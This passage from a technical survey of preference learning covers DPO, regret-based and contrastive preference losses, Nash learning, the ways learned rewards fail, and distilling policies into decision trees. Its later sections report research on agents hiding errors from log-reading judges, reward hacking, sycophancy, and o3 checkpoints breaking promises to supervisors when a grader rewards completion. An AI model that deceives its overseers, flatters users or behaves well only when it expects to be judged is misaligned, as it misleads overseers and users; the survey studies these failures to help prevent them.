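In the first tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO with a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues trained the same 6-billion-parameter model both ways on the Reddit comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, and PPO's about 57 percent. When people compared the two models' summaries, they chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36 percent of the time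 and PPO's 26 percent.

### Judging a segment by its regret

DPO treats a complete answer as one action, but a robot takes many actions in a row, and their results depend partly on chance. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* that the theory behind DPO covers only single-step problems and those where each action has a predictable result. A direct method for control therefore needs a different basis, and one option is to change the assumption about what people judge.

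*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within the clips, so a model that adds up the rewards in each clip predicts that people will prefer the first, though most people would presumably prefer the second.

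Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, meaning how far its choices fall short of the best ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ if the agent always acts as well as possible, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the expected return if it takes action $a$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1)\big).$$

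Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Each move costs 1, except the last, which earns 50, so the best possible return is 46. In one clip, the van drives two moves closer, and in another, it drives two moves further away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each equally often. After the first clip, the van can still earn 48, for a total of 46 and a regret of 0. After the second, it can earn only 44, for a total of 42 and a regret of 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98 percent of the time.

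When results depend on chance, regret measures the decision rather than the luck. Buying a lottery ticket has high regret even if the ticket wins.

To test the model, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards in dollars. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred driving into a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. On answers not used for fitting, the regret model had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing.

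The regret model was better, but neither model predicted individual answers very well. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to always giving the actual answer a probability of 0.57, and a loss of 0.62 is equivalent to a probability of 0.54.

The difference between the models mattered more when the reward was learned from few comparisons. With sets of roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without that batch it did worse than moving at random.

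The participants knew the rewards before they judged anything, but people teaching a robot a new task rarely do. The model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to find, so their participants sometimes failed to do so, but a layman judging chess moves would fail far more often.

### A loss for many steps

Knox and colleagues still fitted a reward, and calculating regret meant estimating $V^*$ and $Q^*$ again each time the reward changed. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid both. They use a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent also earns a bonus, of strength $\alpha$, for keeping its choices random. In this setting, the best policy satisfies

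$$\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is the regret of one step with its sign reversed. The regret of a segment is therefore $-\alpha$ times the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions under the best policy. Putting this into the regret model, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives a loss for each comparison:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_t \log \pi(a_t^w \mid s_t^w) - \alpha \sum_t \log \pi(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)\Big).$$

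The full version also discounts later steps. Suppose a person prefers the first of two segments. The policy gives the two actions in that segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in the second segment 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.20 and 0.05, so with $\alpha = 1$ the model predicts a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, that a person prefers the first segment. Training increases this ratio. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each segment has one action and both segments start from the same state.

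With a limited number of comparisons, many policies have the same loss, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. A robot that follows such a policy may reach states its data doesn't cover. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number between 0 and 1, which makes the loss lower for policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. It was compared with P-IQL, which fits a reward model and then applies offline reinforcement learning. With one comparison for every two segments, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks when the policy received the state as numbers. The two methods were about equal on most tasks when the policy received camera images. Training from images took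 10.2 hours with contrastive preference learning and 16.5 hours with P-IQL, and the methods used 2.1 million and 9.6 million parameters, respectively.

These tests favoured the new method in one respect, because a synthetic labeller chose between segments by their regret. Hejna and colleagues also used real answers from an earlier project, with 100 or 500 per data set. The table shows scores for two simulated robots, each with some recordings that include expert behaviour and others from a policy still in training. Preference Transformer is another method with a separate reward model.

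| Recordings (number of human answers) | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, some expert (100) | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Two-legged walker, in training (500) | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| One-legged hopper, some expert (100) | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| One-legged hopper, in training (500) | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that the result for the walker was bad because a single person had given all the answers by following rules planned in advance. There were also too few answers to train the policy directly, so the researchers first fitted a model that predicts which of two whole segments a person would prefer, and used it to label many more pairs. This is still a separate model of people's preferences, although it doesn't give a reward for each step.

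Khorasani and colleagues use almost the same loss, but without a reference model. In a grid world where moves have random results, their method did better than those with a reward model and came close to training on the true reward. Their labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the result doesn't show how well the method performs on labels from people.

### When preferences go in a circle

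DPO has no separate reward model, but it still assumes that every answer has a score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which no set of scores can fit people's preferences. Three equally large groups of people compare three answers, A, B and C. One group always prefers B to A, another always prefers A to C, and the last always prefers C to B. Each group is evenly split on the other pairs. In the whole population, B then beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two-thirds of the time.

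A score would have to be higher for B than for A, higher for A than for C, and higher for C than for B, which is impossible. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when it scores the three answers equally and predicts an even split for every pair. Munos and colleagues note that such cycles can appear even if each person's own preferences are consistent.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues had dealt with cycles among policies by counting how many others each one beats, but here every answer beats exactly one. Munos and colleagues look instead for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

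$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is the *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player wins if people prefer that player's answer. In the example, the solution gives each answer a third of the time. Any answer the opponent chooses ties with one of the three, beats another two-thirds of the time and loses to the other two-thirds of the time, so overall it wins half the time.

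The Nash policy is also less sensitive to the makeup of the population. If the group that prefers B to A shrinks to 31.3 percent and the others grow to 34.3 percent each, A scores slightly higher than the other answers, so a policy that maximises the score without a KL penalty always answers A. If that group is instead slightly larger than the others, the score-maximising policy always answers B. The Nash policy changes only slightly. In the first case, it answers A and B 34.3 percent of the time each and C 31.3 percent.

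To find the equilibrium for a language model, Munos and colleagues train a *pairwise preference model*, which takes two answers together and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. The policy then generates one answer, and an opponent that blends the current policy with the original one generates another. The policy's reward is the estimated probability that a person prefers its answer. With a KL penalty, an exact version of the algorithm provably converges to the equilibrium. Nash learning therefore removes the single score but keeps a separate model and the reinforcement learning stage.

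On Reddit summaries, an AI judge preferred the best Nash policy to one trained on a reward model about 60 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues say this doesn't show that their approach is better, because the two policies relied on different preference models, which may have differed in quality. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that simple self-play, in which the policy competes against itself, may be unstable, and proposed a more stable version that also works on language models. The practical value of these methods depends on how common cycles are in real data, which can't be determined from the three-group example.

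### Is a separate reward model worth having?

A direct method is simpler. DPO needs only two models, one in training and one frozen, and generates no text during training. A second argument, set out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), is that a reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from the comparisons, so it can't contain more than the comparisons do and may contain less. Sampling new answers from the policy adds no information about people either. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, training with or without a separate reward model leads to the same policy.

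The advantage of a reward model is that it can score answers that nobody has compared. If no comparison mentions pouring bleach on the tablecloth, the DPO loss doesn't directly train the policy to make that answer more or less likely. A policy trained with a reward model can produce the answer and receive a low score, if the reward model generalises well enough. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that methods that learn only from a fixed set of comparisons need data covering the answers of every policy they might consider, while methods that generate new answers need data covering only the best policy's answers. People can also test a reward model on new comparisons before using it to train a policy.

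Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same human comparisons, starting model and loss for both. In the offline version, the policy trained directly on the human comparisons. In the online version, the comparisons were used to train a reward model, the policy generated 25 summaries for each post, and the summaries with the highest and lowest reward formed a new pair for DPO. Across three training runs of each version, with GPT-4o as judge, the online version performed clearly better. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human comparisons.

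Several obvious explanations for the gap failed. A second pass of offline training didn't close it, and nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the online version. The separate reward model predicted held-out comparisons better than DPO's implicit reward, although both learned from the same data. A much smaller reward model was about as good at picking the best of several summaries. Swamy and colleagues think that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and therefore easier to learn from a limited number of comparisons. They present this as unproven, but with less evidence against it than the other explanations.

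In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out which method should perform better when data is unlimited but the models may be unable to represent the right answer.

| | Policy model is good enough | Policy model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model is good enough** | Equal | Separate reward at least as good |
| **Reward model is too limited** | DPO at least as good | Either can win |

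Experiments on GPT-2 tested the table, using a version of DPO that trains on newly generated answers. Training with a separate reward model worked better when half of the policy's layers were frozen, while DPO worked better when only the last part of the reward model was trained.

With limited data, their theory favours a separate reward model. A reward model has to learn only what people value in a finished answer, while DPO has to learn how each token affects the eventual reward. Suppose an answer has 1,000 features and people care about 10 of them. In an artificial two-token task with $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to $10 \ln 1000 / n \approx 69/n$, and DPO's in proportion to $1000/n$. Achieving the reward model's rate requires a search that is too slow in practice, and a faster method has a weaker guarantee. But in tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons,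 a separate reward model also learned preferences better than DPO when data was scarce.

In one of the 2023 experiments, which rewarded positive film reviews, DPO beat PPO both when PPO used a reward model and when it used the true reward. The PPO training itself must therefore have fallen short. Shi and colleagues suggest that DPO won because the reward model was weak, but that can't be the whole explanation.

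More recent results are mixed. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained two families of language model, Qwen and Gemma, on a data set of helpful and harmless dialogues. The table shows how often each trained model beat its family's original chat model over 800 prompts, excluding ties. "Direct reward" is the paper's label for an objective that apparently trains the policy on a reward score.

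| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO only | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward only | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

DPO gave no useful improvement without fine-tuning, but added three or four points after it. Direct reward improved Gemma's results far more, but left Qwen with worse results than fine-tuning alone. The methods were not compared directly, so small differences in the table are weak evidence of which is better.

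A separate reward model seems worthwhile if it is good and the policy can use it to learn from fresh answers. Swamy and colleagues report that developers of the most capable models nearly always trained them this way. DPO makes more sense when computing is scarce or the reward model would be poor. Another option is to have people or an AI judge compare fresh answers from the current policy, then train on the results with DPO. This avoids stale data without a reward model, but every round needs new labels.

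### What is left to inspect

People can examine a separate reward model and correct it before a policy learns to exploit its errors. For example, someone who suspects that the model gives flattery too high a score can add compliments to a sensible answer and see whether the score rises. The reward model can also be much simpler than the policy, or have a form that people can read.

DPO and contrastive preference learning produce only a policy. One can still calculate DPO's implicit reward for any answer, and Swamy and colleagues used it to rank summaries. But the calculation requires the whole language model and its reference, so the implicit reward is no easier to understand than the policy. It also doesn't provide an independent check on the policy. The flattering policy in the first table gives answer B an implicit reward of 2.65 only because the policy has become 200 times as likely to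 write that answer.

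## Where learned rewards go wrong

Fitting a reward model often gives the wrong reward, which makes it more important to be able to test the model separately. Several rewards can fit the same comparisons but lead to different behaviour. The preference model can be wrong about the people who answered, because they could not see what happened or because they disagreed with each other. A reward that is right about nearly everything can still fail when an agent trains hard on it.

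### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the zero point of the reward, and a wrong zero point can lead to bad behavior. Suppose the true reward for the table-cleaning robot is −1 per step plus 100 for finishing. A robot that finishes in 40 steps gets a return of 60, and one that stalls until the time limit of 200 steps gets −200. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes none of the predicted answers to the comparisons, but finishing now returns 140 and stalling returns 200, so the robot learns not to finish.

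*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited comparisons between fragments of any length determine the reward of every step that can occur, if people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Equal-length comparisons can't determine whether a constant has been added to every step's reward, but comparing fragments of different lengths can, because the constant adds more to the longer fragment's total.

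If people compare only whole runs from the start, their comparisons leave more of the reward undetermined, but this extra ambiguity is mostly harmless. For example, the reward might add 3 when the robot approaches the sponge and subtract 3 when it moves away again. Over a whole run, the total of these changes depends only on where the robot starts and ends, so under mild conditions they don't change which policy is best. Changing the reward in this way is known as *potential shaping*.

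Comparing clips of different lengths can therefore solve the problem of the constant, as can training in runs of fixed length, where the constant adds the same total to every policy's reward. Neither remedy helps with steps that cannot occur in training. If every cup in the training kitchen is plastic, the comparisons do not constrain the learned reward for breaking a glass one.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of people who choose A over B shows how large the difference between them is. If people never make mistakes, their choices show only the order, which may not be enough to determine which policy is better on average. Suppose a cautious policy always produces a run worth 1, while a bold one produces a run worth 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The bold policy is better, with an average of 1.5. If the best run were worth 1.5 instead of 3, the order of the three runs would be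 the same, but the bold policy would average 0.75 and the cautious one would be better.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that learning from comparisons is nearly as easy as ordinary reinforcement learning under three conditions. The true reward must be one that the reward model can express, the curve that links differences in reward to answers must be known, and the curve must never become flat. Their method places a program between the people and an ordinary learning algorithm:

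1. The program keeps a set of all the rewards that fit the answers so far.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the program checks whether the rewards in the set nearly agree on it. If they do, it supplies that number without a query.
3. If they don't, people repeatedly compare the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory. The program converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and removes the rewards that no longer fit.

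The algorithm needs no more practice than it would if it were given the reward, and the number of queries depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how long the agent trains. But the flatness condition weakens this result, because the bound on queries grows with the inverse square of the curve's smallest slope. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 where two returns are equal and 0.0066 where they differ by 5, and that drop raises the bound about 1,400-fold.

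When more than one reward still fits the answers, most methods just use one of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all of them. With the two rewards for the table, finishing loses at most 60 compared with the best choice, and dawdling loses up to 260, so the robot should finish. The worst-case loss also shows whether the answers are informative enough to act on. This is mostly theory so far. Their efficient algorithm handles only the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy is than another, and they tested it in a single illustrative experiment.

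### People who cannot see everything

All of this assumes that people judge what actually happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people who see only a record of it. In the paper's example, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can try to install a second package, CUDA. It can run the installation normally, run it with error messages suppressed, or stop. The people comparing its runs see only the log.

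A successful installation gives a return of 11, a logged failure −4, a hidden failure −5, and stopping 1. The trouble is that a hidden failure and a decision to stop leave the same log. Suppose that people who see this log think a hidden failure is 50 percent likely. They then value it at $0.5 \times (-5) + 0.5 \times 1 = -2$, which is better than a logged failure. If the installation works half the time, the expected returns are:

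| | Normal installation | Errors suppressed | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Return as people judge it from the log | 3.5 | 4.5 | −2 |

A reward model fitted to these people's answers learns the values in the second row, so the agent learns to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. If hiding a failure carries an extra penalty of $r$ (1 in the table), suppression earns the higher learned reward whenever people's suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$, or 0.83 here. In simulations, the trained agent switched behaviour exactly at this threshold.

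Making people more suspicious can cause the opposite problem. Suppose their suspicion is 0.9 and the installation works only one time in ten. The agent should stop, but stopping looks like a hidden failure, and people value it at −4.4. The agent therefore attempts the installation with full logging, for a true expected return of −2.5. This is *overjustification*, where the agent accepts a lower true return to make a better impression. Using DPO, which skips the reward model, doesn't help because the same argument applies.

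The obvious remedy is to build people's beliefs into the preference model, so that it compares what they believe happened rather than what actually happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training had failed, and it produced the best policy in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the case in the table because a successful installation leaves the same log with or without suppression, so people's answers can't be used to work out how they value the two outcomes separately. The remedy also requires knowing what each person believes about things they can't see, which seems much harder than showing them more. Lang and colleagues mention combining judgments of logs, which are easy to collect, with some judgments based on full information, which are harder to collect.

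### People who want different things

People may disagree even when they see everything, and a reward model normally pools their answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an assistant that helps students apply to college. Some need information about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students, and the rest would rather not read about it. If mentioning the grant is worth 10 to one student in five and −1 to the others, the average is 1.2, so the assistant should mention it. But 80 percent of the answers favour leaving it out, so the fitted score for leaving it out is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ higher than the score for mentioning it. The gap would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 to the students who need it.

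Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled preferences ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes that all pairs are compared equally often and that the reward model can fit any pattern. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so its average is 60 percent. B beats A 40 percent of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70 percent. The reward model therefore puts B first, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that preference training inherits from the Borda count.

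B is not obviously the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last. A more practical worry is that labellers can gain by lying. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. Their reward model instead outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wide where people disagree. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, without labeling which pairs were which. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and how often it scored the more helpful answer higher on ordinary prompts.

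| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging answers by the low end of their range roughly halved the first kind of error but worsened the second by two points. Without this caution, the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1 percent of the time. The test covered only reward models, not chatbots trained on them. The method also lowers the score of anything people disagree about, so it would probably favor leaving out the Pell Grant too.

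One person can also have conflicting aims, such as speed and safety in driving. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people could not compare, but *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats "incomparable" as an informative answer. Its reward has a separate number for each aim, and an incomparable pair shows where the aims conflict. The paper proves that no model that handles such answers sensibly has a convex loss, which makes the reward harder to fit. The work is theoretical, and someone still has to decide how much speed to give up for safety.

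### Too much optimisation

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues saw game scores collapse when they trained new Atari agents on frozen reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this problem in language models. Asking people to judge a model at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained policies on those learned rewards.

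The gold reward rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how useful the learned reward is at the start, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. Both depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20 and falls to zero when it is about 148.

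Overoptimization also occurs in training without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline.

How far can training safely go with a given number of comparisons? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this for a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two limits apply. A policy with a KL divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, the best of which is at most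 about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln 2M}$ above average. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}.$$

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles $\ln M$, which raises the limit by only about 40 percent. The formula also suggests a sensible KL budget of roughly $\ln M$, which is 7 for a thousand comparisons and 14 for a million. A larger budget risks optimising the reward model's errors, while a smaller one leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused.

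Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of running reinforcement learning. Studies of this design also treat the gold model as right by definition, so they leave out the errors that people make.

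Whether a reward model with a low average error leads to a good policy depends on the data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic data sets on which a reward model achieves that error and still leads to a bad policy. Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows a robot throwing plates, and the reward model scores that clip far too high. The average error is tiny, but a robot trained on this reward may learn to throw plates constantly. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, as in language-model training, does not remove the problem in general.

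### The wrong cue

One source of such errors is *causal confusion*, in which a reward model rewards something that merely accompanies what people value, such as the lighting in the clips where the table ended up clean. New comparisons between clips filmed under the same conditions won't reveal the mistake, because the lighting also predicts which of those clips people prefer.

Tien and colleagues studied this systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Their reward models predicted held-out comparisons almost perfectly, yet policies trained on them performed badly. Irrelevant features, mistaken answers to comparisons and missing information about the state all made the problem worse. Training then drove the policies into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

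Reward models for text often mistake length for quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used test pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model picked the better answer only 34 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

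Learned rewards can also encourage flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

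The warning signs were weak. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels at the time, not whether the advice turns out well, so this case involved the limits of what users could judge as well as optimisation. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed.

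### Uncertainty, new queries and repairs

An agent does most damage where the reward model is confidently wrong, so one remedy is to measure the model's uncertainty. The usual way is to train an ensemble of reward models and distrust rewards on which they disagree. But models trained on the same comparisons can all learn the same wrong cue and so agree on a wrong reward.

Duan and colleagues instead changed the form of the reward. Their model describes each answer with a list of factors and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Most factors and weights are close to zero, none can be negative, and each has a range of plausible values. With 40,000 training comparisons and a small language model, the ordinary reward model predicted 68.8 percent of new comparisons correctly, an ensemble 69.9 percent, and the factor model 74.2 percent. On the pairs with misleading length, the correlation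 between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

They also trained a chatbot on this kind of reward. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained chatbot in 51 percent of their judgments and the original in 31 percent. This shows that the training helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the new form of reward.

Another remedy is to keep asking new queries during training, which stopped the Atari agents from exploiting loopholes for long. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use new queries to repair a faulty hand-written reward. One of their examples rewards self-driving cars for the average speed on a highway. The cars learn to block the on-ramp, so that nobody can merge and slow the traffic down. The method keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it:

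1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Compare its runs with those of an ordinary reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.
3. Fit the correction to all the answers so far. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, a penalty keeps the correction close to zero. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the fit favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one.
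4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

The penalties are based on a guess that written rewards usually fail by giving too much reward for something bad. They fade over the rounds in case the guess is wrong.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small gardening task, with a synthetic labeller giving all the answers. Within the budgets they tried, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. After two rounds it was well ahead in all but the traffic task. The alternatives were often unstable, and some got worse as they received more answers. The repair was not always complete. In the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. The method has also not yet been shown to work on learned rewards as well as written ones.

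### What the policy learns to pursue

These remedies all improve the reward. But a policy that pursues high scores behaves exactly like one that pursues its developers' aims, as long as the scores reward those aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

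The researchers made two copies of a saved version of the model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They put this information in training documents because a model might recognise a statement in its prompt as a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

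| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, models also sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The trend's strength varied by task. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

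In this experiment, a grader is any automatic scorer, so the results don't measure the specific effect of training a model on human comparisons. They do suggest that new queries can't fix every problem with a learned reward, because people can mark down only the bad behaviour they see, and they won't see any from a policy that behaves well whenever it predicts that it will be judged.

### Would a readable reward help?

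If people could read a reward model, they might find some of these faults before training began. A bonus for every step, or for every extra paragraph, would be visible in the model. Researchers have diagnosed one case of causal confusion by reading a reward tree. The factor model of Duan and colleagues is a partial step toward readable reward models. GPT-5 suggested a meaning for the model's most important factors, but nobody checked whether people could use these descriptions to find a fault.

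Reading a reward model would not expose every problem. A rule that rewards a log without errors looks sensible unless the reader knows that the agent can suppress the errors. The score for leaving out the Pell Grant doesn't show whether one student in five was mildly annoyed or badly harmed. Reward-seeking is a property of the policy, so even a perfectly clear reward model would not reveal it.

A readable reward model may fit people's answers less well, which leaves more errors for a policy to exploit. To test whether readability helps, researchers could plant known faults in readable and ordinary reward models of similar accuracy, give people the same time to find and fix them, and compare the resulting policies.

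## Interpretable policies trained on a given reward, from 2018

To see what a policy has learned to do, people need to be able to read the policy itself, not just the reward model. Most work on readable policies doesn't use human comparisons. Researchers take the reward as given, usually from a standard benchmark, and look for a short decision tree or program that gets as much reward as possible.

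### Why trees are hard to train

A neural network learns by small adjustments. If raising one weight slightly makes good actions slightly more probable, the training algorithm raises it. Small adjustments to a decision tree don't provide this guidance. For example, the three-node tree for the cart and pole pushes right if the pole's velocity is above a threshold. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.001 leaves the action unchanged in nearly every state and flips it in the rest. For any given state, the slope of the action with respect to the threshold is therefore zero, except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. Switching the test from the pole's velocity to the cart's position also can't be done in small steps.

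Ordinary tree-growing algorithms don't need gradients. CART, the standard one, adds one test at a time, choosing the test that best separates examples with different labels. But it needs a fixed set of states labelled with the right actions, and reinforcement learning supplies only rewards. Any change to the tree also changes which states the agent reaches next, as Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPOT*. Bastani and colleagues tried an older method that regrows the tree at every training step. After 200,000 practice runs with the cart and pole, it scored 104 out of a possible 200 points.

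### Copying a neural policy into a tree

VIPER, a method Bastani and colleagues proposed in 2018, gets its labels from a neural policy that has already learned the task. Training a simple policy to imitate a complex one is called *distillation*.

1. Run a policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the neural policy, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the neural policy would take there, and add the new examples to the old ones.
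3. Draw a sample from all the examples, favouring states where a wrong action is costly.
4. Grow a tree on the sample with CART.
5. Repeat, and keep the tree that does best in tests.

Running the tree matters because its mistakes lead to situations the neural policy never got into, and it needs to learn how to recover from them. That idea comes from an older imitation algorithm, DAgger. What VIPER adds is the weighting in step 3. Each state gets the weight

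$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the regret of the worst action: the return the neural policy would lose by taking it once and then carrying on as usual. Suppose the neural policy would earn 100 from a state with the pole upright, and 99 after the wrong push. The weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall and the wrong push leaves a return of only 1, the weight is 99, so the tilted pole enters the sample 99 times as often.

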